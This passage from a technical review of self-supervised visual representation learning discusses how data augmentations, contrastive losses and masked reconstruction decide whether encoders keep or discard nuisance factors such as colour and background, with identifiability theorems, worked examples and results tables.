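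Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that a model can still learn about objects when the two views of each image have matching colours. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, they retrained DINOv2, which does not use InfoNCE. Its main loss trains one network to match the output that a slowly changing copy of itself gives for another view of the same image. In one variant, they cropped the two views differently but gave both the same colour changes, so the training images remained varied while the colours within each pair still matched. If the model had relied on colour instead of objects, ImageNet accuracy should have fallen sharply. It fell by 1.3 points after training on ImageNet, and by 0.4 points after training on 142 million images. With only cropping and masking, the model trained on 142 million images scored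 83.4%, against 84.4% with the full set of alterations.

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that colour distortion helps mainly by supplying more varied images, not by making the encoder insensitive to colour. This is hard to reconcile with SimCLR's finding that stronger colour distortion did not help a network trained with labels. However, the two results concern different losses, and Moutakanni and colleagues acknowledge that methods other than DINOv2 might behave differently.

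Such comparisons also depend heavily on tuning. When trained on ImageNet alone, DINOv2 with cropping as its only augmentation reached 46% with settings chosen for the large datasets and 73.5% with settings chosen for ImageNet. Part of SimCLR's 22-point loss without colour alterations could likewise come from using settings that suited training with those alterations.

An encoder can recognise objects accurately and still be sensitive to colour. Moutakanni and colleagues made 16 altered copies of each of 100 images and measured how similar the representations of the copies were. The average similarity was 0.69 for the model trained with all the alterations and 0.56 for the one trained with cropping only. The cropping-only model recognised objects almost as well, but its representations changed more when the colours changed.

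## When does matching two views provably remove a nuisance factor?

Colour distortion makes colour an unreliable clue for matching two views, but the experiments described so far do not show whether it removes colour from the representation or only weakens its influence. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that matching views can remove such a factor completely while keeping everything the views share. The proof requires strict conditions that real augmentations only partly meet.

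### Content is whatever the views share

The theorem treats an image as the output of a renderer $f$, which turns a list of hidden variables, such as an object's shape, position and colour, into pixels. The hidden variables form two blocks, $c$ and $s$:

$$x=f(c,s),\qquad \tilde{x}=f(c,\tilde{s})$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ is an augmented view of it. The content block $c$ is identical in both, while the style block $s$ may change to $\tilde{s}$. This is the only distinction between content and style, so content can be trivial and style can be important.

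The renderer must be smooth and invertible, so that an image determines its hidden variables exactly. The variables must be continuous, and every combination of their values must be possible, though some may be rare. Each style variable must have some chance of changing between views, and when it changes, it must be able to take any value in some neighbourhood of the old one. The style variables need not all change at once; a horizontal flip changes objects' positions but not their colours.

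Unlike most earlier theorems of this kind, this one does not require the hidden variables to be statistically independent, and content may even cause style. For example, cows may mostly stand on grass, as long as a cow on sand is possible.

The encoder $g$ has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2-H(g(x))$$

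The first term is the alignment term from the previous section. The entropy $H$ is largest when the outputs fill the available space evenly, so it has the same role as the uniformity term. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of negatives grows. According to the theorem, every smooth encoder that minimises this loss has the form $g(x)=h(c)$, where $h$ is invertible. The representation then contains all the content and no other information about the image. However, $h$ can be any invertible map, so a linear probe may fail to recover a variable that the representation fully determines.

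The proof starts from an ideal encoder that ignores style and spreads the content evenly over the output space. This encoder has perfect alignment and the highest possible entropy, so any other minimiser must have both. If a minimiser's output depended on a style variable, changing that variable would change the output for some range of images. Augmentation makes such changes with positive probability, so alignment would not be perfect. The output therefore depends on content alone, and a smooth function of the content that fills the output space evenly must be invertible.

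This is compatible with Robinson and colleagues' proof that an encoder can reach the lowest loss while suppressing shape, because the two results assume different numbers of outputs. In Robinson and colleagues' example, one feature is enough to fill the output space, so the encoder can ignore the others. In the theorem, the output space has as many dimensions as the content, and a smooth encoder must use all the content variables to fill it. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder fewer outputs than that in simulations, it learned a mixture that left out part of the content. When they gave it more, it used the extra outputs for style, because this raises the entropy. Nobody knows the right number of outputs for real photographs.

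The main simulation used five content variables and five style variables. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variance in each block that a nonlinear regression on the representation explains.

| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence among the variables | $R^2$ for content | $R^2$ for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
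| 75% | Within each block, and of style on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 in the last row is consistent with the theorem, because content partly determines style in that simulation, so style can be estimated from content alone. Similarly, if the kind of bird predicts the background, then recovering the background from a bird's representation is weak evidence that the encoder has stored it. In the third row, dependence within the content block reduces its effective dimensions, which leaves the encoder room for some style.

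### A test with rendered objects

To test the theorem on images, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered scenes. Each scene shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, under a coloured spotlight in front of a coloured background. Ten continuous variables describe the positions, rotation and hues. The object's own variables depend on its class, and some also depend on the surroundings. Hares, for example, tend to blend in with the background.

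The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained with InfoNCE and eight outputs. Some runs used views made with ordinary image operations, and others used views made by changing chosen variables of the scene itself, which matches the theorem's assumptions more closely. The table gives accuracy for the class (chance is 0.14) and $R^2$ for the other variables.

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
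|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Hues changed in the scene | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Positions changed in the scene | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Positions and hues changed in the scene | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

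With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background hue perfectly and nothing about the class. Combining the same kind of crop with colour distortion gave perfect classification, so the crops must have contained enough of the object to identify its class. This is the colour shortcut from the SimCLR experiments, in a setting where every factor is known.

The theorem does not predict the failure, however. Cropping changes neither background hue nor class, so both are content and the encoder should keep both. It did keep both when the positions changed in the scene itself, with scores of 1.00 for class and 0.97 for background hue. The loss function can therefore preserve both factors, which suggests that the image operations caused the failure.

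The effects of augmentations are also hard to predict. Small crops and colour distortion removed the background hue, but when von Kügelgen and colleagues added image rotation, a linear regression could explain 34% of the hue's variance. The loss matters too. They repeated the experiment with Barlow Twins, which uses no negatives and decorrelates the encoder's outputs. With small crops and colour distortion, $R^2$ for background hue was 0.85 at one weighting of the decorrelation term and 0.16 when that weight was ten times larger.

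### A nuisance that never changes counts as content

The theorem defines content as whatever the augmentation always leaves unchanged, so a nuisance factor that is always the same in both views counts as content, and the encoder is guaranteed to keep it. For example, two crops of an X-ray share the contrast and noise of the machine that took it. Unless some augmentation changes these properties, an ideal encoder records them as accurately as it records the lungs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore advise particular care in medical imaging. Augmentation can also remove useful information. Colour distortion, for instance, would make an ideal encoder discard the ripeness of a tomato.

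If no image operation can imitate the nuisance, the two views can come from different sources, such as two scanners that image the same tissue. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) summarises the proven results for such data. When each sample has a counterpart in the other source, training an encoder to represent both identically recovers the content under mild conditions. Without counterparts, an encoder can at best make the overall distribution of representations the same for both sources. This alone is not enough to recover the content, so proofs need further assumptions, such as that content and style are statistically independent.

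Another approach would accept the nuisance as content but give it its own coordinate, which a user could then delete. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem does not allow this, because it recovers the content only as a block in which the variables may be mixed. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) lets the content factors themselves vary across views, around a mean fixed for each image, and records the strength of each augmentation. In a Gaussian model, these recorded strengths are enough to identify the individual factors, apart from their order, scale and zero point. The supporting experiments use dSprites, a set of simple shapes, and augmentations aimed at factors known beforehand, so a nuisance that nobody has thought of would remain a problem.

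### When the signal varies too

Even the useful part of an image changes between consecutive video frames. For example, gusts of wind make a bouncing ball's path partly random, and camera flicker is random too. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, asked how an encoder could distinguish the ball's motion from the flicker, since neither is fully predictable.

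In their model, an observation depends on a signal and a nuisance. The encoder's outputs must be predictable from a context, such as the preceding frames. The central assumption is that the nuisance is private to each observation:

$$\text{nuisance}\ \perp\ \text{context}\ \mid\ \text{signal}$$

The condition is that the context provides no further information about the nuisance once the signal is known. Fresh camera noise in every frame satisfies it, but a watermark does not, because the earlier frames reveal it.

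The theorem also requires that the context shifts the signal in every direction, that the true and learned predictions both belong to the exponential family (a standard family of probability distributions that includes the Gaussian), and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. In the Gaussian case, the signal is then a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs plus a constant. This is a stronger result than recovery up to an arbitrary invertible map, because linear regression can recover the signal from the outputs. Mikulasch and Zenke verified most of the proof with Lean, a computer proof checker.

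The ball example shows why private nuisance can be told apart from random movement. The ball's actual position, including the effect of gusts, is evidence of where it was earlier, but the flicker is not. An encoder that keeps all the available information about the context must therefore keep the position, while keeping the flicker adds no such information. Because the predictions are Gaussian, the outputs must then be linearly related to the signal.

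The theorem concerns the ideal loss, but in simulations the results depended heavily on how the training procedure estimated the entropy of the outputs. The signal had 5 to 20 dimensions and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps, and a fresh 15-dimensional nuisance was mixed in at every step. With two of the four estimators, $R^2$ for the signal was at least 0.98 throughout. The kernel density estimator, which Mikulasch and Zenke relate to SimCLR, did worst, with $R^2$ falling from 0.83 for 5 signal dimensions to 0.44 for 20.

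They also deliberately broke the privacy assumption by making two of the five nuisance dimensions persist from step to step with correlation $\lambda$. The signal had five dimensions too, and the encoder had only five outputs, so it could not keep everything. The table shows $R^2$ for the signal and for the two persistent nuisance dimensions.

| Entropy estimator | Signal, $\lambda=0$ | Signal, $\lambda=0.5$ | Signal, $\lambda=0.8$ | Nuisance, $\lambda=0.5$ | Nuisance, $\lambda=0.8$ |
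|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Log-determinant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Stein | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

With three of the estimators, the encoder did not encode the nuisance at $\lambda=0.5$, but at $\lambda=0.8$ the nuisance often replaced part of the signal. The scores at $\lambda=0.8$ varied greatly between the five runs, so the encoder probably kept the nuisance in some runs and not in others. The encoder seems to keep whatever is most predictable, and it reliably kept the full signal only when the signal was clearly more predictable than the nuisance. A fixed background or a hospital's scanner is the same in both views, which is a more severe violation than any in this test.

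Even private nuisance can remain in the representation if the encoder is overcomplete, meaning it has more outputs than the signal has dimensions. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and the entropy term favours filling the spare outputs with something. Mikulasch and Zenke tested this with pairs of Causal3DIdent images in which the object's position, rotation and hue were correlated across the pair, while the background hue was unrelated. These seven signal variables left three of the encoder's ten outputs spare. $R^2$ for the background hue ranged from about zero with the log-determinant estimator to 0.54 with the nearest-neighbour one.

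Choosing too few outputs is also harmful, because the encoder loses some of the signal. Mikulasch and Zenke suggest choosing too many. In the Gaussian case, they prove that the surplus nuisance occupies separate directions, independent of the signal, so a linear probe can ignore it. But if the nuisance happens to predict the label in the probe's own training set, the probe can use it.

### When augmentation confuses classes more than backgrounds

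Augmentation changes many nuisance factors sometimes, but not reliably. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse this case with an augmentation graph. Each possible augmented image is a node, and the weight of the edge between two images is the probability that augmentation produces both from the same original. Edges can connect images from different groups. For example, tight crops of a waterbird photograph and a landbird photograph may both show a few feathers and a lot of water, so either crop could have come from the other photograph.

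Consider the four groups of the Waterbirds dataset, with the same number of images in each, and treat each group as one node. Suppose that the relative edge weights are 0.6 within a group, 0.2 between groups with the same background but different birds, 0.15 between groups with the same kind of bird but different backgrounds, and 0.05 between groups that differ in both. (The weights are described in words here because Hamidieh and colleagues swap the meanings of their symbols $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between the definitions and the example.) With the groups in the order waterbird on water, landbird on water, waterbird on land and landbird on land, the weights form the matrix

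$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2&0.15&0.05\\0.2&0.6&0.05&0.15\\0.15&0.05&0.6&0.2\\0.05&0.15&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

For the spectral contrastive loss, which the previous section introduced as a simpler relative of InfoNCE, training amounts to minimising $\lVert A-FF^\top\rVert^2$. Each row of $F$ is the representation of one group. An encoder with $k$ outputs does best by using the $k$ eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a pattern across the groups that $A$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. This matrix has four:

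| Pattern across the groups | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | Nothing | $0.6+0.2+0.15+0.05=1$ |
| $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | Water from land | $0.6+0.2-0.15-0.05=0.6$ |
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | Waterbirds from landbirds | $0.6-0.2+0.15-0.05=0.5$ |
| $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | Matching from mismatched birds | $0.6-0.2-0.15+0.05=0.3$ |

An encoder with two outputs uses the first two patterns, so it represents every bird on water by the same vector and does not encode the kind of bird. An encoder with three outputs keeps both factors, but the groups are $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$ apart along the background direction and only $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ apart along the bird direction.

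The four groups are equally large, so the background does not predict the kind of bird in these data, and the preference for the background comes from the augmentations alone. The gap between the two eigenvalues is $2\times(0.2-0.15)=0.1$. The gap is positive whenever augmentation makes different kinds of bird on the same background look alike more often than it makes different backgrounds behind the same kind of bird look alike.

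A small gap can have a large effect on a classifier. Suppose we train a widest-margin linear classifier on the three outputs, using only labelled images of birds on matching backgrounds. This classifier weights each direction by the distance between the groups along it. For a landbird on water, the background adds $0.6/2=0.30$ to the score for "waterbird" and the bird subtracts $0.5/2=0.25$. The total is positive, so the classifier mislabels this bird and, by symmetry, every waterbird on land. If the two eigenvalues were swapped, it would classify all four groups correctly.

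Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers can rely on the nuisance even after pretraining on balanced groups. In this small model, that happens only when the labels are unbalanced or there are too few outputs. With three outputs and balanced labels, a linear classifier could separate the birds perfectly.

To check whether real augmentations behave like this, they trained linear classifiers on CLIP's features to tell two groups apart and tested them on heavily augmented images. A high error rate suggests that augmentation often makes the two groups look alike. They repeated the measurement on representations from SimSiam, an SSL method without negatives, trained on each dataset. The table gives average error rates in per cent. Random guessing would give 50% on groups of equal size.

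| Dataset (class; nuisance) | CLIP: same nuisance, different class | CLIP: same class, different nuisance | SimSiam: same nuisance, different class | SimSiam: same class, different nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour; gender) | 10.4 | 3.7 | 18.9 | 15.7 |
| ColoredMNIST (digit; colour) | 31.6 | 8.3 | 37.3 | 3.2 |
| MetaShift (cat or dog; indoors or outdoors) | 16.3 | 13.6 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
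| Waterbirds (bird; background) | 25.3 | 11.2 | 44.9 | 9.4 |

In all four datasets, classifiers confused different classes that shared a nuisance value more often than different nuisance values within a class. When both class and nuisance value differed, the error rates on CLIP's features were only 2.8% to 7.8%. The most striking result was for SimSiam on Waterbirds, where classifiers could hardly tell the two kinds of bird apart on the same background but recognised the background nine times out of ten. As expected from the model, balancing the groups before pretraining did not consistently improve worst-group accuracy.

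These error rates are an imperfect measure of the edge weights. Birds may be harder to recognise than backgrounds even without augmentation, and the raw error rates do not separate this difficulty from the effect of augmentation. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained their encoders without colour jitter, so their augmentations left colour, the nuisance in ColoredMNIST, largely unchanged. This made colour close to being what von Kügelgen and colleagues call content.

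### How real augmentations depart from the assumptions

Real augmentations rarely divide the hidden variables into some that never change and others that do. A crop of a few pixels can cut out the object, and blurring alters its outline a little. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, therefore let every variable change, each to its own degree:

$$p(z^+\mid z)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i\Lambda_i\,(z_i^+-z_i)^2\Big)$$

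Here $z$ and $z^+$ are the hidden variables of the anchor and the positive. Variable $i$ hardly changes between them if $\Lambda_i$ is large, so it resembles content, and it resembles style if $\Lambda_i$ is small. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' model is the limiting case in which $\Lambda_i$ is infinite for content.

InfoNCE gives differences in all outputs the same weight, and Rusak and colleagues argue that this partly explains why encoders lose information about variables that change a lot. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, learns a separate weight for each output. They prove that it recovers all the variables, including the style-like ones, up to a rotation or reflection among variables with the same $\Lambda_i$. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AnInfoNCE preserved more of the information that InfoNCE discards, but classification accuracy fell. Discarding what the augmentations vary thus seems to help with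 recognising objects.

Image operations can also produce pictures that the assumed renderer could not. Each coloured element of a Causal3DIdent scene has a single hue, but colour distortion changes colours in about three independent ways. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that this extra variation can create new properties shared by both views, which the encoder may learn instead of the class. Operations also tend to change several variables together. For example, rotating an image both turns and moves the object, but the theorem requires each set of changing variables to vary freely around its old values.

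Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out a further gap: these theorems assume unlimited data and training that has reached the best possible loss. Mikulasch and Zenke narrow it for a special case, in which everything about the signal is Gaussian and the encoder has exactly as many outputs as the signal has dimensions. If training ends at a distance $\Delta$ from the best possible value of the objective, the error in recovering the signal obeys

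$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\text{signal}-(Az+b)\rVert^2\le\frac{e^{2\Delta}-1}{\rho^2}$$

where $z$ is now the representation, $A$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of the linear readout, and $\rho^2$ is the share of the signal's variance that the context can predict. Take a signal with five dimensions of variance 1 and $\rho=0.9$. For $\Delta=0.05$ the bound is 0.13 out of a total variance of 5, so recovery is nearly perfect. For $\Delta=0.5$ it is 2.1, and for $\Delta=1$ it exceeds 5 and guarantees nothing. For real images nobody knows $\Delta$, because the best possible value is itself unknown.

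The DINOv2 models of Moutakanni and colleagues fit the idea of content better than the small encoders trained on Causal3DIdent do. When cropping is the main augmentation, colour and the object are both content, so an encoder with enough outputs should keep both, and the cropping-only DINOv2 model largely did. However, DINOv2 prevents collapse without negatives, and von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to methods that do this, such as BYOL. Reizinger and colleagues also leave open how much the choice of augmentations depends on prior knowledge about the data.

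## Why do reconstruction-based models encode nuisance factors?

In reconstruction-based learning, encoding a nuisance factor lowers the loss if the factor helps to predict pixel values, whereas in contrastive learning it lowers the loss if the factor helps to identify the positive. Lighting, colour and background all help to predict pixel values, and they usually affect many more pixels than the small details that distinguish one kind of object from another.

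### Squared error measures variance, whatever the variance means

Suppose a decoder receives a representation $z$ and makes the best possible prediction of the image $x$. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbb{E}[x\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the total pixel variance, which no encoder can change. The second is the part of that variance that $z$ explains, so an encoder can lower the loss only by keeping attributes that explain pixel variance.

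Suppose the background fills 80% of the pixels in a set of bird photographs, and its brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The beak fills 1% of the pixels, and its brightness has a standard deviation of 0.3. Encoding the background's brightness lowers the mean squared error of the reconstruction by 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. Encoding the beak's brightness lowers it by 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, about 36 times less, even if the beak identifies the species and the background does not.

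For a linear autoencoder without masking, this preference has an exact form. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, give the derivation for a single output. The encoder turns a centred image $x$ into the number $r^\top x$, where $r$ is a vector of length 1, and the decoder returns $Q\,r\,(r^\top x)$ for some scale $Q$. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the pixels, the expected loss is

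$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-Q\,r\,r^\top x\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-(2Q-Q^2)\,r^\top\Sigma r$$

The best scale is $Q=1$. The loss is then smallest when $r^\top\Sigma r$, the variance of the data along $r$, is largest. The direction of largest variance is the first principal component, so training this autoencoder amounts to principal component analysis (PCA). A linear autoencoder with $K$ outputs keeps the first $K$ principal components, which are perpendicular directions in descending order of variance.

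### Where the useful information lies

PCA would be harmless if the directions of largest variance were also the most useful ones. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They removed some principal components from every image and then trained a network with labels on what remained. Images reduced to the top components, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, allowed 45% test accuracy. Images reduced to the bottom components, which explained only 20%, allowed 55%. (The two sets overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.)

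The comparison is uneven because the bottom set contains many more dimensions than the top set. In natural images, the variances of successive components fall off very fast, so a few top components explain most of the variance. This imbalance in dimensions may account for part of the ten-point difference. An autoencoder with limited capacity would still encode the top set.

Backgrounds worsen the mismatch between reconstruction and classification. Balestriero and LeCun measured how well a linear model predicts the labels from the top $K$ components. For images without a background, the two tasks agreed closely with $K$ at only 20% of the input dimension. For TinyImagenet, whose images have backgrounds, agreement grew only in proportion to $K$ and was complete only when the encoder kept every dimension. Finer classes and higher resolution also reduced agreement.

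A large encoder can keep the bottom components as well, but it learns them late. Balestriero and LeCun found that their deep autoencoders learned the top components first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. They suggest that this is why masked autoencoders, whose accuracy on ImageNet is still rising after 1,600 passes through the data, benefit from long training.

Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether an encoder has learned the useful components. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. The two reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but their classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The labels explain why one did better, but the equal errors show that the reconstruction loss hardly distinguishes between the two, much as an InfoNCE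 loss near its minimum does not indicate whether an encoder has learned shape.

Training an autoencoder to reconstruct clean images from corrupted ones can change how it ranks components, but only for some kinds of corruption. Suppose a component has variance $\lambda$ and training adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The noisy component then explains $\lambda^2/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of the clean one's variance. This quantity rises with $\lambda$ for any $\sigma$, so the order of the components stays the same. Balestriero and LeCun prove that such noise has no effect on any later task. Masking does change the order. In their linear analysis, it helped classification on CIFAR-100, but on a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where the components best for reconstruction already suited classification, it hurt unless it hid single pixels.

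### What changes when the target is hidden

Medina Moreira and colleagues explain what masking does to the preference for variance. Like MAE, their autoencoder predicts the hidden parts of the input from the visible ones, but it hides each single coordinate with probability $\rho$. With and without masking, the loss has a term of the form $-2Q$ times a reward, which depends on the direction $r$:

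$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top\Sigma r\qquad\qquad\text{masked: }\rho(1-\rho)\,r^\top(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,r$$

Here $\operatorname{diag}\Sigma$ keeps the diagonal of $\Sigma$ (the variances of the coordinates) and sets everything else to zero. Coordinate $j$ can help predict coordinate $i$ only when $j$ is visible and $i$ is hidden, which happens with probability $\rho(1-\rho)$ if the two are different. A coordinate is never both visible and hidden, so its own variance drops out and only correlations between different coordinates remain.

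A small example shows how much this can matter. Four coordinates have independent noise of variances 9, 1, 1 and 1, plus a shared signal of strength 4 along $(1,1,1,1)/2$. The covariance matrix then has 10, 2, 2, 2 on its diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Without masking, an encoder that copies the noisy first coordinate has a reward of 10, while one that follows the signal has (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 + 4 = 7. The best direction has a reward of 10.5 and lies 15 degrees from the noisy coordinate and 45 degrees from the signal. With masking, and leaving out the common factor $\rho(1-\rho)$, the noisy coordinate has a reward of 0 and the signal has a reward of 3, the maximum over all directions.

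Besides the reward, the loss includes a quadratic penalty, $Q^2$ times a quantity that grows with the variance of the visible inputs the encoder uses. This penalty tends to favour clean coordinates over noisy ones, which gives the signal a further advantage here.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Medina Moreira and colleagues turn this into a theorem about images with many coordinates. Coordinate $i$ of an image is

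$$x_i=\sqrt{\beta/d}\;\lambda\,u_i+\sqrt{\gamma_i}\,z_i$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\beta$ the strength of the signal, $\lambda$ the signal's value in this image, and $u$ the signal's direction, common to all images. The noise $z_i$ is independent across coordinates, and $\gamma_i$ is its variance. The signal and the noise are Gaussian. The variances $\gamma_i$ have an average of 1, a lower bound above zero and a finite second moment. The number of images $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, while $\beta$ and $\rho$ stay fixed.

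Under these assumptions, the masked linear autoencoder partially recovers the signal if its loss averages over all possible masks and $n/d$ exceeds some finite threshold. With probability approaching 1, every direction that minimises the loss then has a squared cosine with $u$ of at least some positive constant, which may be small.

The unmasked autoencoder fails at every fixed ratio $n/d$, in the sense that its cosine with $u$ tends to zero, if the noise variances have no upper bound. It also fails if they have an upper bound $\gamma_+$ and satisfy

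$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\gamma_+-\gamma}\right]<1,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma^2}{(\gamma_+-\gamma)^2}\right]=\infty$$

The first condition means the signal is too weak to stand out from the noisiest coordinates. The second means enough coordinates have variances close to the maximum. In one of the paper's examples, the variances range from 0.25 to 2.5, with lower values more common. At $\beta=1$, the left side of the first condition is 8/9, so PCA misses the signal even though no coordinate is extremely noisy.

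This result requires uneven noise. If every coordinate has the same noise variance, the noise adds equally to $r^\top\Sigma r$ in every direction, so it cannot change which directions PCA selects. Using a method from statistical physics, Medina Moreira and colleagues predict that the masked and unmasked autoencoders then need the same amount of data.

They also trained deep networks on real images, without random cropping or flipping. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they measured how often the correct class was among a linear probe's five best guesses, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. A vision transformer trained without masking peaked at 38.96% after only six passes through the data. With 75% of the patches hidden, the score was 51.20% when each image kept the same mask throughout training and 68.78% when it received a new mask each time. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional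 autoencoder also did better with new masks than with fixed ones. Without masking, the autoencoder's probe accuracy peaked after 16 passes and then declined, even though its reconstruction error kept falling on both training and held-out images.

The gap between fixed and new masks comes from the number of distinct prediction tasks, not from a different reward, since both kinds of training hide patches at random. For weak signals, the theory predicts that when three quarters of the input is hidden, a single fixed mask per image requires about 2.7 times as many images as new masks.

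The low unmasked score could come from the preference for variance, but it could also arise because the transformer can nearly copy its input. Its encoder outputs 768 numbers per patch, as many as the patch has colour values (16 × 16 × 3). Its decoder is narrower, at 512, but this still allows a close copy. The linear autoencoder in the theorem has a single output, so it can keep only one linear combination of its input values.

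### A nuisance shared by all patches survives masking

The theorem assumes that everything except the signal is independent noise, so different coordinates share only useful information. In real images, patches can also share nuisance factors. A colour cast tints every patch of a photograph, and a microscope slide has the same stain throughout. The theorem does not cover such factors, but we can infer what happens to them from the formula for the masked reward.

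To the four-coordinate example we now add a nuisance of strength 8 along $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$, which raises two coordinates while lowering the other two. The new rewards are below, again without the factor $\rho(1-\rho)$.

| Direction the encoder follows | Unmasked reward | Masked reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy coordinate | 12 | 0 |
| Shared nuisance | 11 | 5 |
| Signal | 7 | 1 |

Masking still removes the reward for the noisy coordinate, but the reward for the shared nuisance is now five times the reward for the signal. The nuisance keeps its advantage when the quadratic penalty is included. With 75% of the coordinates hidden and the best scale $Q$ for each direction, following the nuisance lowers the full loss by 0.91, while following the signal lowers it by 0.04.

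The small number of coordinates exaggerates the ratio. If both factors were spread evenly over 196 coordinates, the number of patches in an MAE image, the masked rewards would be 7.94 and 3.94, close to the strengths of 8 and 4. Masking therefore changes little for factors that extend over the whole image, and reconstruction favours the one with the larger variance, as PCA does.

Masking probably removes sensor noise from the representation, because the noise differs from pixel to pixel, but not a colour cast, a stain or, when the hidden part is a future video frame, a static background. A visible patch reveals the tint of the hidden ones, so recording the tint lowers the loss. Similarly, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that, for matched views, an ideal encoder keeps whatever the two views share. In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about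 masked autoencoders, writing that visible and hidden patches often share only background and that a mask can cover a small object completely. They hid principal components instead of patches, so that the remaining input still contained information from all parts of the image, and obtained better classification on CIFAR-10, TinyImagenet and three sets of medical images.

How the target is prepared also matters. Medina Moreira and colleagues trained their transformer to predict pixel values standardised within each patch. This standardisation removes uniform changes in brightness or contrast from the target, but a colour cast remains if the three colour channels are standardised together.

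Trained models retain information that has little to do with what an image shows, though the clearest case is position rather than colour. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) computed the principal components of patch representations from eight models and checked which components responded in the same way to real photographs and synthetic noise images. In all six models trained with masked prediction, including MAE, the two most content-independent components encoded whether a patch was on the left or right and at the top or bottom. DINO, which only matches views, and DeiT3, which trains with labels, did not show this pattern.

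One explanation is that masked prediction requires a model to encode where patches belong as well as what they contain. The models being compared differ in size and training data, which weakens the comparison. Position is available in every environment and need not cause errors when the data change, but it takes up leading components of the representation that could otherwise carry content.

### When does matching views beat reconstruction?

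Joint-embedding methods match the representations of two views, with or without negatives. They do not have to reproduce the nuisance, which should be an advantage when the nuisance is large. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) work out when this is an advantage.

They assume that the data consist of perpendicular components, each carrying either signal or nuisance. The nuisance is Gaussian, and its value in one image is independent of the signal and of its value in other images. Augmentation adds some ordinary random variation and a fresh draw of the nuisance multiplied by a number $\alpha$. If $\alpha=0$, augmentation does not imitate the nuisance. The encoder is linear and has as many outputs as there are signal components.

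Their Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 give the exact solution for each family of methods. With unlimited data, both solutions amount to giving every component a score and keeping those with the highest scores. If a component has variance $v$ in the data and augmentation adds variance $a$ to it, the scores are

$$\text{reconstruction: }\frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}}\qquad\qquad\text{joint embedding: }\frac{v}{v+a}$$

The joint-embedding score is the share of a component's variance that comes from differences between images rather than from augmentation, so doubling both variances leaves it unchanged. The square of the reconstruction score is the same share multiplied by $v$, so a component with a large variance has an advantage even when augmentation disturbs it.

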